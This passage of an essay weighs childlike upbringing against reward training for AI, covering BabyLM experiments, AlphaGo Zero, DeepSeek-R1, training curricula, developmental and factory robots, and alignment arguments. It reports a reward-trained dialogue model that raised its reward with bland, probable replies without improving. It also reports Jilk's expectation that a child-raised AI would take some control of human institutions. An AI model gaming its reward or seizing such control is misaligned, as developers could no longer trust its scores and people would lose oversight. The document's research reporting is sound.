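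Bazin and colleagues found no consistent pattern across the studies they reviewed. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP, a grammar test, whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. In another study, models trained on a mixture containing 75 per cent transcribed speech outscored those trained on Wikipedia on a test of rarer grammar. Performance did not drop notably as that mixture grew from 10 to 50 million words and its share of child-directed speech fell from 40 to 18 per cent.

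Specific features of child-directed speech might help even if child-directed speech as a whole doesn't. In a study that received an award from Hu and colleagues, Haga and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase sentences from conversations with children, imitating the way caregivers repeat themselves. Changing the proportion of these paraphrases could improve a model's scores, though the researchers couldn't say what proportion was best. A developer could use this kind of repetition without imitating other parts of childhood.

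It isn't clear that children need child-directed speech either. Bazin and colleagues cite research on the Tsimane, a foraging and farming people whose children hear very little of it. They also cite studies which found that child-directed speech matters a good deal for children learning English and that overheard speech has a limited effect.

### A model trained only on conversation

Child-directed speech might fail to help partly because researchers usually cut it into separate sentences before training, which removes the connection between a question and its answer. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues therefore trained a model on three-turn exchanges between children and the people talking to them. In one exchange, a child says "all gone", the mother asks where the kitty is, and the child says "all gone" again. The model had 135 million parameters and made ten passes through 10 million tokens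 of these exchanges.

The dialogue model was poor at grammar. It scored 56 per cent on BLiMP, compared with 72 for the BabyLM organisers' baseline for the interaction track. On Zorro, which uses simpler vocabulary, it scored 65.5, compared with the baseline's 77.7. These comparisons are unfair, because the baseline had trained on the full BabyLM corpus, about ten times as much text. But the dialogue model also did worse on BLiMP than entries in the track limited to 10 million words.

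The researchers then tested whether the models could pick a fitting reply. Each question paired a caregiver's utterance with two possible replies of the same length, the child's real one and one taken from elsewhere in the data. They removed cases in which the reply repeated the caregiver's words, so that a model couldn't succeed just by matching words. The dialogue model chose correctly 64.3 per cent of the time and the baseline 58.1 per cent. Some advantage was to be expected, because the dialogue model had trained on exactly this kind of exchange, but it had learned something from conversation that the baseline had not learned from ten times as much mixed text.

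Next they tried two ways of improving its replies. The first was *preference training*, which shows a model a better and a worse answer and adjusts it to make the better one relatively more likely. They used 18,000 pairs, each with a child's real reply and a random one. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own replies to a caregiver and received a score for each. They tried four ways of scoring:

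- the number of words it shared with a reply written by a larger language model imitating a child
- how similar its meaning was to that reply
- a mark from 0 to 5 given by another language model
- how probable the larger model considered the reply, compared with ten replies of its own

| Model | Grammar (BLiMP) | Choosing the fitting reply |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline, about ten times as much text | 72.2 | 58.1 |
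| Dialogue model | 56.1 | 64.3 |
| With preference training on children's real replies | 55.6 | 68.4 |
| With preference training on generated replies | 55.5 | 64.9 |
| With reward for shared words | 55.1 | 62.0 |
| With reward for similar meaning | 56.4 | 61.1 |
| With reward from a language model's marks | 55.3 | 60.6 |
| With reward for probability | 55.1 | 63.7 |

Preference training on real replies raised the score to 68.4, while all four kinds of reinforcement learning lowered it slightly. None of these methods made much difference to grammar.

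The fourth reward function shows what can go wrong. It was calculated as

reward = 2 × (share of the larger model's ten replies that were no more probable) − 1

At first the dialogue model's replies typically beat six of the ten, for a reward of 0.2. During training the reward rose to about 0.6, which meant beating eight. The model learned to earn the reward but became no better at recognising how a real child would reply. A reply can be highly probable because it is bland and would fit almost anything. The language model that did the marking almost never gave a 0 or a 5, so the average mark rose by only about half a point before it began to fall.

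Reward was therefore no better than conversation as a substitute for ordinary pretraining here. If the low grammar scores count against a childlike upbringing, the failure of reinforcement learning also counts against the claim that reward is enough. Neither is strong evidence, because Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues called the work a pilot study, didn't search for the best training settings, and sometimes had unstable runs. Preference training also had an advantage, because its examples had the same form as the test questions. Three of the four reward-trained models improved at keeping track of objects in boxes, from 30.7 per cent to between 34 and 36, but the fourth, which was rewarded for shared words, fell to 16.2.

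The larger model had been told to answer like a natural-sounding child, but training on its replies helped by only about half a point, compared with about four points for children's real replies. This gap matters for anyone who hopes to replace caregivers with AI. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues conclude that a language model can easily imitate the surface features of such talk but has trouble producing authentic exchanges.

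### A larger model as the caregiver

The 2025 interaction track tested a simulated caregiver more generally. A small student model could learn from a larger teacher model chosen from an approved list, which included an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. The student could train on at most 100 million words, including any the teacher wrote for it, and could write at most 100 million of its own. An AI teacher saves a human caregiver's time, but it has trained on far more words than any child hears, so only the student's training data is child-sized.

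The organisers' own interaction model, for example, was trained in 20 rounds. In each round, the student read the first half of a passage and wrote a continuation, which the teacher corrected for grammar, coherence and relevance. The student then trained on the corrected text, and after that on preference data that ranked the teacher's version above the student's. Parents similarly answer "yes, he went" when a child says "he goed".

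The winning team used reinforcement learning instead. The student continued a story, and the teacher scored the result for coherence, readability and creativity. Charpentier and colleagues give these results for the main systems trained on up to 100 million words:

| System | Track | Language tasks | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner, story-telling with a teacher's scores | Interaction | 54.4 | 20.8 |
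| Organisers' interaction model (GPT-2) | Interaction | 54.1 | 20.4 |
| Plain GPT-2 | Text | 55.4 | 17.1 |
| GPT-BERT, best version on language tasks | Text | 63.0 | 18.5 |
| The same GPT-BERT, tested as a next-word predictor | Text | 57.8 | 23.8 |
| GPT-BERT, best version on human-likeness | Text | 60.2 | 26.5 |

The 8.6-point gap on language tasks between the interaction winner and the best text model, GPT-BERT, is weak evidence about the effect of teaching, because GPT-BERT has a different architecture and training objective. The closest comparison is between the organisers' interaction model and plain GPT-2, which share the GPT-2 Small design. The interaction model, which had a teacher, scored 1.3 points lower than plain GPT-2 on language tasks and 3.3 points higher on human-likeness. Charpentier and colleagues do not give the winner's architecture, but its scores are almost the same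 as those of the organisers' interaction model.

A difference of 3.3 points is weak evidence that a teacher makes a model more human-like. The same GPT-BERT's human-likeness score differed by 5.3 points depending only on whether it took the tests by filling in blanks or by predicting the next word. A text-only model also had the highest human-likeness score in the table.

Charpentier and colleagues thought interaction could produce good models and wanted to keep exploring it, but judged it "not currently as effective as simply pretraining on natural language corpora". Only four teams had entered the track. The organisers dropped it as a separate competition in 2026 because, according to Choshen and colleagues, there were too few entries and none had outperformed the models in the Strict track. Entrants may still use a teacher in the text tracks.

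The contest's rules also bar a teacher from revealing the probabilities it assigns to each word, unless the teacher's own training text counts towards the student's limit. Without those probabilities, the teacher cannot provide the token-by-token grading used in on-policy distillation, which is the most informative kind of AI teaching. The interaction track therefore tested only a teacher that could correct and score the student's writing.

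Other simulated caregivers have had some success at particular skills. In *Babysit a Language Model from Scratch* (2025), Ma, Wang and Chai alternated ordinary training with trials and demonstrations. A GPT-2 student tried to continue a text, and a model that had trained for longer demonstrated its own continuation. The student's reward depended on how "old" its attempt seemed, with age measured in training steps. According to Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, this student learned words better than models that only predicted text. Another team rewarded a model for sentences unlikely to make a parent ask something like "what?". The model produced fewer ungrammatical sentences, but its scores on BLiMP and Zorro showed little or no consistent improvement. A third team had a model summarise a passage for a listener, which then answered a question from the summary alone. The reward changed how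 the model wrote but didn't improve its scores on language tests.

In these studies, interaction mostly improved the skill that the teacher or the reward targeted, which fits Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues' results with preference training. This pattern also makes BLiMP a rather poor test of what a caregiver contributes, since people talk mainly to communicate, and a model can do well on BLiMP without taking part in a conversation.

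### Adding pictures

Pictures have not made language easier for models to learn in the BabyLM contests. Children hear words while looking at the things the words refer to, which suggests that pictures should help, but none of the three teams that entered the picture track in 2024 beat the organisers' baselines. The only entry in 2025 scored 26.7 on tests that combined pictures and language, compared with 49.7 for the better baseline. Takmaz, Bylinina and Dotlacil, in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* (2025), confirmed an earlier finding that models trained on both pictures and text tend to do worse on tests of language alone.

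Blind children learn language largely without trouble, so sight isn't essential. But the pictures in these experiments were also a poor imitation of what a baby sees. The organisers supplied 2.9 million captioned images from existing collections. A caption describes its picture, while a parent may talk about a ball the child has just dropped or a grandmother who isn't there. Film from a baby's head camera, like Chen Yu's recordings, shows the same few rooms and faces repeatedly, from the baby's height, as the baby moves. A model that fails with captioned photographs might still learn from such film.

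The organisers, Charpentier and colleagues, acknowledge that the image data they supplied, which a separate network had already converted into numbers, may also have limited what entrants could achieve. Training the visual and language parts of a model together from scratch might have worked better.

### The learner or the upbringing

In the BabyLM experiments, a standard network trained with one or two parts of a childhood usually does no better than it would on ordinary text. This may be because the network can't use what it has been given, just as a wolf raised by people couldn't learn to speak.

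Bazin and colleagues make a version of this argument. If language models learned as children do, making their training more like a child's experience should clearly affect the results. It mostly doesn't, so models and children probably learn differently. Children may come with assumptions about language that the models lack. They may also respond to things that the models can't detect in a transcript, such as gestures, tone of voice, the object that parent and child are both looking at, and whether the speaker is their caregiver.

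For a developer who uses today's networks, this is still a good reason not to spend much on child-directed speech. It is a much weaker argument against people like Tenenbaum and LeCun, who want to change the learner as well as its experience, because the experiments haven't tested their proposals. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) points out that the BabyLM task doesn't require a complete simulation of a child. Researchers also disagree about what a realistic corpus would contain, so the share of child-directed speech in "childlike" corpora ranges from none to all of the text.

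The student models in these experiments may also have been too limited to benefit from a teacher. A modern chatbot can follow an explanation it has just read without any change to its parameters. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained within BabyLM's data limit can't reliably do this, and they cite research in which the necessary mechanisms developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. BabyLM allows 1 billion words, counting repeats. So a teacher could score a student's story or rewrite its sentences, but it couldn't usefully explain what was wrong with them. Turing wanted most of the teaching to happen through language, but a student can't be taught that way until it can learn from explanations.

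## What reward-trained and infant-like systems have achieved

Finished systems are better evidence of how far either approach can go at large scale than small language models trained on as many words as a child hears. Developers have used reward to train a program that plays Go better than any human and models that solve competition mathematics problems. Roboticists who copy infant development have achieved much less, though with far fewer resources.

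### Go with and without human games

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles. In both versions, one neural network first learned to imitate experts by predicting their moves in recorded games, then improved through reinforcement learning. A second network learned to predict the winner from a position. During a match, the program used both networks to guide its search through possible sequences of moves.

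DeepMind then trained a program without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which was given the rules and began by playing at random. For each move in training, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by its network's current guesses. This search usually found a better move than the network would have picked alone. Training then adjusted the network to choose moves more like the search's and to predict the results of games more accurately. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

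AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained over several months. After 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. Its sample efficiency was very poor, since a person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. But the games took no human time and were finished within days.

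AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee exaggerates the benefit of training without human games, because DeepMind had also redesigned the network. Silver and colleagues tested the new design separately. A more modern type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging AlphaGo's two networks into one added around 600 more. A 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games.

Two other comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of the human games. In one, the researchers trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict expert moves. It played better at first and remained better at predicting those moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. In the other, a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for about 40 days on 29 million games, played AlphaGo Master, which used the same basic algorithm and network design but also human games and hand-written features. Master had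 won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 games to 11.

In Go, copying people gave less than a day's head start and no lasting advantage. This is strong evidence that reward can be enough without human examples, at least in a game that suits it. Go suits it because a computer can apply the rules perfectly, so practice games are the same as real ones and the winner is always clear. The search also gave the network a better move to learn from at every position, which is far more guidance than a single result at the end of each game.

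### Self-play as an automatic curriculum

A beginner who only played world champions would lose every game and learn very little, much like a learner guessing at the 20-step task. Self-play avoids this because the opponent is always about as good as the learner. Even when both sides move at random, one of them wins, which gives the learner a result to learn from. The opponent improves along with the learner, so the learner keeps winning about half its games, which is when each result is most informative. Because the difficulty rises without anyone writing lessons, self-play is an automatic curriculum, and the objection to human effort in "The Bitter Lesson" does not apply to it.

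AlphaGo Zero learned Go in an order that only partly matched the human one. After three hours it focused greedily on capturing stones, as human beginners do, and after 19 hours it could handle influence and territory. It discovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, then came to prefer variations nobody had known. But it understood "ladders", runs of captures that can stretch across the board, only much later in training, whereas people learn them in their first lessons. Teaching it in the human order would have meant spending time on ladders when it evidently didn't need them yet.

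Researchers have since adapted self-play to subjects that have no opponent. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, describes two systems in which a model sets problems for a solver and is rewarded for those near the limit of the solver's ability. In Absolute Zero, the reward is one minus the solver's success rate, so a problem that the solver gets right 10 per cent of the time yields 0.9 and one it always gets right yields zero. A problem it never gets right also yields zero. In R-Zero, the reward is highest when about half of the solver's answers agree with its most common answer.

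### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without the usual training on example answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose later versions cover the model, explains that the reward came entirely from fixed rules. The model earned one reward for correct mathematical answers and working code, and another for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format. No person or second model judged the reasoning itself.

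During reinforcement learning, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for very good school pupils, rose from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent. It learned to write long chains of reasoning because they led to correct answers, without copying examples that people had written for the purpose.

But the answers were hard to read, and the model mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes the mixing to the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was trained on text in several languages, mainly English and Chinese. The reward depended on the final answer and the format, so switching languages halfway through a proof didn't lower it.

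DeepSeek repaired these faults in a second model, DeepSeek-R1, by adding stages:

1. The developers collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style and trained the base model to imitate them.
2. They applied reinforcement learning to reasoning tasks, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. The model wrote many answers. The developers kept the best, mixed them with material that didn't involve reasoning, and trained the model on about 800,000 examples in all.
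4. A last round of reinforcement learning covered every kind of request. It added rewards from neural networks that predict people's preferences, to make the model more helpful and less harmful.

According to the survey, the developers could safely use the broader rewards only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. The stages form a kind of curriculum that has little in common with childhood, starting with imitation and ending with training in good behavior.

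R1-Zero is good evidence that developers can leave out worked examples and still get correct answers. It is sometimes cited as proof that reward alone is enough, but it wasn't tested without pretraining. Its name recalls AlphaGo Zero, which began with random play, but R1-Zero began with a pretrained model that could already solve about one competition problem in six. A network with random weights would have written gibberish and never earned a reward. Even R1-Zero's tendency to mix English and Chinese came from human text.

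Leading developers disclose little about how they trained their 2026 reasoning models. Anthropic's brief outline for Claude Opus 5 and the fuller account of Apertus 1.5 both fit the pattern of R1's training. Neither account shows how much of a commercial model's ability comes from each stage, or how its developers choose the tasks.

### Why the success rate matters

Training by reward depends on choosing suitable tasks, even when nobody wants a curriculum. DeepSeek used *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). As in the chess experiment, a model trained this way learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts get the same score.

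Suppose the model makes eight attempts and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All eight succeed with probability p⁸, and all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸. The chance of a mixed result, which is the only useful kind, is therefore

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

The probability that eight independent attempts include both a success and a failure is about 0.08 when the success rate is 1 per cent (1 − 0.01⁸ − 0.99⁸) and about 0.99 when it is 50 per cent (1 − 2 × 0.5⁸).

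| Success rate on each attempt | Chance that eight attempts give a mixed result |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99.2% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

At a 1 per cent success rate, a developer needs about 100 attempts to get one useful group of eight. At 50 per cent, almost every group is useful. Problems that are too easy waste as many attempts as those that are too hard.

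The waste is large in practice. Before training a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, Koyluoglu had it attempt each of 37,970 mathematical problems eight times. The model failed every attempt on 34 per cent of the problems and succeeded every time on 17 per cent. During training on randomly chosen problems, the share of groups of attempts that were useless fell only slowly as the number of attempts per problem increased, from 62 per cent with four attempts to 48 per cent with eight and 31 per cent with 32.

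Developers told Barber and Denain that they want a success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent at the start. The formula helps explain this, since 15 to 22 per cent of groups of eight are useful at those rates. It doesn't explain the suggestion to drop a task at about 70 per cent success, when 94 per cent of groups would still give a mixed result. Perhaps there is too little left to gain by then.

If the success rate is zero, choosing among problems can't help, and developers have to change the task. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes the same remedies that work for the 20-step task, including starting closer to the goal and giving a more informative reward. The DELTA-Code method, for example, first rewards a program for each test it passes, and later rewards it only if it passes them all. Developers can also generate problems at whatever difficulty they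 need. In *RLVE* (2025), each environment has a difficulty setting, so a model learning to sort lists can move on to longer ones.

### Selecting problems by difficulty

Koyluoglu's own method tries to predict which problems will give mixed results before the model attempts them. It sorts the problems into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. For each bin, it estimates how mixed the results currently are and how uncertain that estimate is. To pick a problem, it draws a random value from each bin's plausible range and chooses the bin with the highest value. Estimates for bins it hasn't tried recently become more uncertain, so those bins are sometimes chosen. The method can therefore detect when the model starts to solve problems it previously couldn't.

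Koyluoglu compared his curriculum with random selection under ten ways of dividing up the training batch, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. The curriculum did better in seven of the ten. On average, random selection raised accuracy on new problems from 37.5 to 40.9 per cent, and the curriculum raised it to 41.6, a gain about a fifth larger. At their best settings, random selection scored 41.6 per cent and the curriculum 42.9. However, random selection reached a modest target of 40.5 per cent with half as many attempts.

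Simpler methods provide much of the same benefit. The next table compares several ways of choosing problems, with eight problems and eight attempts in each training step. Koyluoglu chose this setup partly because it was one of the two where his method most outperformed random selection, so the differences are probably larger than usual.

| How the problems are chosen | Accuracy after training | Attempts generated per step |
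|---|---|---|
| At random | 40.24% | 64 |
| At random, after removing problems the untrained model always or never solved | 41.22% | 64 |
| With fixed weights that favour harder problems, leaving out the same extremes | 41.57% | 64 |
| By Koyluoglu's continually updated estimates | 42.25% | 64 |
| At random, discarding groups without a mixed result and generating more | 42.51% | 137 |

Assessing the problems once before training recovered half to two-thirds of the gain. The last method did slightly better than Koyluoglu's but generated more than twice as many attempts. Koyluoglu's method also saved attempts outside mathematics, matching random selection's best accuracy on a programming task with 63 per cent of the attempts.

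Other experiments also found benefits from curricula. In *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a curriculum replaced questions the model had mastered with harder ones. Using 13,100 questions in each pass, it beat random selection from 100,000. It only matched the simpler policy of leaving out easy questions, but that policy also needed all 100,000. *AdaCuRL* (2025) reports better final test results than with shuffled problems, as well as higher rewards during training, which would be expected if the curriculum supplied easier problems. Difficulty estimates from the model itself worked better than those from a stronger model, so difficulty has to be measured on the learner. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) trains a predictor to estimate whether a question the model has never seen will give mixed results.

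*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) compared training curricula and found that no order of easy and hard problems had a consistent advantage. It used artificial arithmetic and logic problems whose difficulty could be controlled exactly, for example by the number of reasoning steps. The models had between 0.6 and 9 billion parameters, and each received the same number of updates, with problems either mixed at random or ordered from easy to hard, from hard to easy, or through mixed ranges of difficulty. In one case, training on problems of one to five steps raised a model's success rate on problems with 11 or more steps from 3 per cent to 27 per cent with random mixing and to 28 per cent with the easy-to-hard order.

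This held even where a curriculum should have helped a lot. On another kind of arithmetic problem, the same model at first solved only 4 per cent of the hardest examples it trained on. By the formula, eight attempts at such a problem would give a mix of right and wrong answers only 28 per cent of the time. After training, the model solved 94 per cent of them with either a curriculum or random mixing. Random mixing included easier problems of the same kind throughout, and what the model learned from those probably carried over. Mordig and colleagues acknowledge that a curriculum might speed up learning without changing the final result, and that larger models or messier problems might behave differently.

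Two more studies give little support for training in a fixed order of difficulty. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) reports that going from easy to hard left a model relatively better at hard problems, and going from hard to easy left it relatively better at easy ones, but neither matched random mixing overall. Models again seem to retain what they practised last and forget some of what came before. Mixing in 20 per cent of earlier problems helped mainly on the easier ones. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) reports that order affected mathematical reasoning, but the better direction depended on the model, the task and the measure of difficulty.

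These results are compatible if selecting problems and ordering them have different effects. Leaving out problems that the model always or never solves avoids wasted attempts. Arranging problems from easy to hard mostly doesn't help when the set already includes plenty of solvable ones.

Selecting by difficulty usually works, but nobody fully understands why, and one of Koyluoglu's findings complicates even the explanation above. Across his ten arrangements, the share of useless groups that his method removed did not correlate with how much it improved accuracy. The variety of difficulty within each training step predicted the improvement much better, but when he increased that variety directly, accuracy rose by much less than the correlation implied.

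Reward training has a limited effect on what a model can do. Koyluoglu's method made the model more reliable, mainly on problems it already solved in most attempts before training. On a test of 500 problems, each trained model solved about 36 that the untrained model had failed in all 16 attempts. But two runs with identical settings differed on about 32 such problems, so most of these successes were probably luck.

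### Curiosity as learning progress

The idea of practising what is neither too easy nor too hard has a separate history in robots designed to develop like infants. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, a pioneer of this field, and his colleagues built robots with *intrinsic motivation*, a reward that comes from learning itself and not from completing a task. The most obvious version would reward surprise, but a robot that sought surprise would happily watch a detuned television forever, because nobody can predict the flicker. Oudeyer and colleagues rewarded *learning progress* instead, in the following way:

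1. Before each action, the robot predicts what the action will do.
2. It acts and measures how wrong the prediction was.
3. It groups similar situations together and keeps a record of its errors in each group.
4. For each group, it subtracts its recent average error from its earlier average error. The difference is its learning progress.
5. It usually chooses the activity with the most progress, but sometimes tries another at random in case things have changed.

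Here is an invented example, with errors on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at a blank wall | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Watching a flickering screen | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Pushing a ball | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Stacking blocks | 48 | 47 | 1 |

The robot pushes the ball until it can predict the ball's movement well. Its error then stops falling, and it becomes less likely to choose that activity. By then it may have learned enough about moving objects for its predictions about blocks to start improving, so it switches to the blocks. Like self-play, this creates an automatic curriculum. Oudeyer and colleagues tested a method of this kind on a small robot dog on a baby's play mat. The robot started with aimless movements and later concentrated on particular toys, in an order nobody had programmed.

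Koyluoglu notes that researchers who use learning progress to choose training tasks usually count declines in performance as well as gains, so that a learner also returns to things it is forgetting. His own method measures how mixed the results are. The two measures usually agree if a model improves fastest on problems of medium difficulty. They disagree about a problem that the model still fails but is starting to understand, which learning progress would favour. They would also disagree about guessing a coin toss, because a model would be right half the time, so its results would almost always be mixed, but it would never improve.

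Developers train language models in a way that closely resembles one part of childhood, working at the edge of one's ability. They left out the infant's body and caregivers.

### How far infant-like robots have got

In *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, a position paper first issued in 2023, Stefik and Price (2024) propose robots that develop through childhood as people do, starting with a few inborn abilities and learning the rest by handling objects, imitating, playing and eventually talking. They criticize mainstream developers for aiming straight for adult abilities. As an example of what goes wrong, they cite a system that captioned a photograph of a bronze horse and rider "A man riding a horse down a street next to a building". People know from experience that real horses don't stand still on pedestals. A single caption from about 2015 is weak evidence about today's systems, but it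 is still reasonable to argue that some common sense comes from living in the physical world.

Even so, they concluded that the abilities of developmental AIs "so far do not surpass those of pre-toddler children". They favour the approach, so their conclusion is stronger evidence than the same one from a critic. Researchers had built robots that could recognise and handle objects, and separate computer models of planning, curiosity and language learning. The models still needed adapting to a robot that learns from its own experience. There were also gaps in gestures, speech, reading and writing, and without communication a robot can't learn most of what people learn from one another.

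To show how much a toddler can do, Stefik and Price describe a boy building a tower of blocks while his father carries an armful of parcels to a cupboard. When the father struggles at the door, the boy runs over without being asked, opens it and holds it. He has to realise that his father wants to put the parcels away, that freeing a hand to open the door would mean dropping some of them, and that he himself could help. A robot would need most of the abilities on Stefik and Price's list to do the same.

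They kept this judgement in their April 2024 revision, and later work on infant-like learning hasn't clearly overturned it. The curious robot that Agarwal described is encouraging, but it existed only in simulation and was compared with another machine, not a toddler.

### Factory robots in late 2026

Robots trained without an infant-like stage have improved quickly. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, describes it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), reports that DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquids with a pipette. Success rates were 30 to 100 per cent higher than an earlier model's, depending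 on the type of task, and the robots worked 20 to 30 per cent faster.

Some individual tasks improved far more than that range suggests. The technology outlet 智东西, in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), gives these figures:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
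| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands while a second model kept track of the whole job. The robot succeeded 96 per cent of the time. According to 凤凰网, DeepMind had not disclosed how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or whether it kept pace with the line. A reader quoted by 智东西 said that one failure in 25 is a lot for a factory. At that rate, a job that needed 20 successes in a row would be completed only 44 per cent of the time.

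These robots can do things no toddler could, and on a narrow measure of useful work they are far ahead of any robot taught like an infant. Their lead over toddlers is smaller, since a two-year-old can use a brush and dustpan, if clumsily, and will also fetch them without being told. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes an earlier model, Gemini Robotics 2, as able to control a humanoid from its feet to its fingertips and adapt to a new machine in a few hours, but slow and clumsy at the most intricate tasks.

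This progress also did not come from reward alone. Google built the first model in the series in 2025 on its Gemini language model and trained it partly on demonstrations by people who steered robots remotely. This method, teleoperation, is one of the nine ways of teaching that Bieger and colleagues listed.

### Unequal resources and checkable tasks

Reward-trained systems have had far more money, data and computation than developmental robotics. DeepMind generated 29 million games of Go for one program, and Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over a billion dollars in a year on training environments. A robot that learns by handling real objects also gains experience only in real time, while AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games every second. The weak results of developmental robotics may therefore mean that the approach doesn't work, or that nobody has tried it on a scale where it could.

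The success of reward doesn't settle this either. AlphaGo Zero beat a network that imitated experts, but nobody raised a third Go program like a child for comparison. Koyluoglu and Mordig and colleagues compared ways of choosing or ordering problems for models that had already read enormous amounts of human text. Their results are useful to a developer improving such a model, but they don't show whether a different kind of learner would need less text, which is the question that matters to Tenenbaum and LeCun.

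Reward has also done best where success is easy to check. A program can count the score in Go, compare a mathematical answer with the known one, run code against tests, or check whether a bracket is in the right container. The boy's help at the cupboard door would be much harder to score, because the score would have to depend on what the father wanted, whether he welcomed the help, and whether the boy would have done better to leave him alone. R1-Zero had a mild form of this problem within mathematics. Its reward measured accuracy but not readability. Its answers became more accurate but remained hard to read, and DeepSeek had to go back to human examples and preferences to make them readable.

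## Arguments about whether an upbringing could instil values

Parents want a child to hold a cupboard door for someone carrying parcels because the child cares about that person, even when nobody is scoring the child's behaviour. Some people who propose raising an AI like a child hope for the same result. Their argument is about alignment, so it doesn't depend on whether an upbringing is a quick way to learn mathematics or grammar.

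### Learning from caregivers

Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, argues that people already face the alignment problem whenever they raise children. The obvious way to align an AI, having it work out what people want and help them get it, could fail because people are often poor judges of what they want. Gopnik would rather write her column than scroll through bad news, but she finds the scrolling hard to resist, so a machine that inferred her goals from her behaviour might get them wrong. An intelligent agent would also have to revise its goals as the world changed, so a goal that its makers fixed in advance would soon be out of date.

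In her view, caregivers pass on the values of earlier generations while giving children a safe place to try out new ones, which is harder than instilling a fixed goal. The children grow up to share many of the older values but can reject some of them.

Gopnik also distinguishes care from a contract. Most theories of cooperation assume a bargain in which each side gives something up because the other does. A baby has nothing to offer, so the carer takes on the baby's interests as her own. The distinction matters for AI because people might have little to offer a system far more capable than they are. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) describes a similar argument by the writer Brian Christian. He thinks alignment methods have been moving towards caregiving as they have gone from writing behaviour by hand to designing rewards, then to learning from demonstrations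 and people's judgements. He expects the roles to reverse eventually, with AI looking after people.

Gopnik writes that caregivers "somehow" succeed, and she credits both children and adults with the mental abilities that make this possible, but she doesn't explain how to build the child's side of the relationship. She also isn't proposing to raise a chatbot. In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, recorded in October 2025, she treats current AI as a cultural technology rather than an intelligence.

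David Jilk and three colleagues made a more definite proposal in 2017. It concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a human range of abilities, built by imitating the brain's computations. They would work out how human social drives operate and install those drives in the system before raising it in a loving family. They thought the drives might be essential to its intellectual development as well as its safety.

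Jilk, in *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself*, later called this a "devil you know" strategy. He argues that since nobody can prove such a complex system is safe, developers should build the kind of mind people have the most experience with. People have raised children for millennia and have a century of psychological research to draw on. An AI raised this way would have many changeable values, as people do, instead of relentlessly pursuing one goal.

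Jilk admits that the makers of an AI raised like a child couldn't know what its adult goals would be, any more than parents can know their child's. He also expects the AI to take some control over human institutions, to stop people destroying themselves with nuclear or biological weapons. Many people would regard an AI taking such control as a failure of alignment.

### A lever without its machine

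Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment, attacked the idea of simply raising an AI in a loving family in a 2008 essay, "The Detached Lever Fallacy". The name comes from a television story he had heard about. The heroes board an alien ship that can pass through asteroids, find the lever that makes it do so, and fit the lever to their own ship. On television this works. Yudkowsky thinks that a family's kindness is only a lever, and his argument goes roughly like this:

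1. How a learner responds to its surroundings depends on the learner. Sending a lizard to college doesn't produce an educated lizard.
2. Responding differently to different surroundings takes more machinery than always doing the same thing. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs everything required to grow the coat, plus a way to sense cold and a connection between the two.
3. Children who respond to kindness by becoming kind have machinery of this sort, which evolution built. Nearly all children have it, so people notice only the upbringing, which varies.
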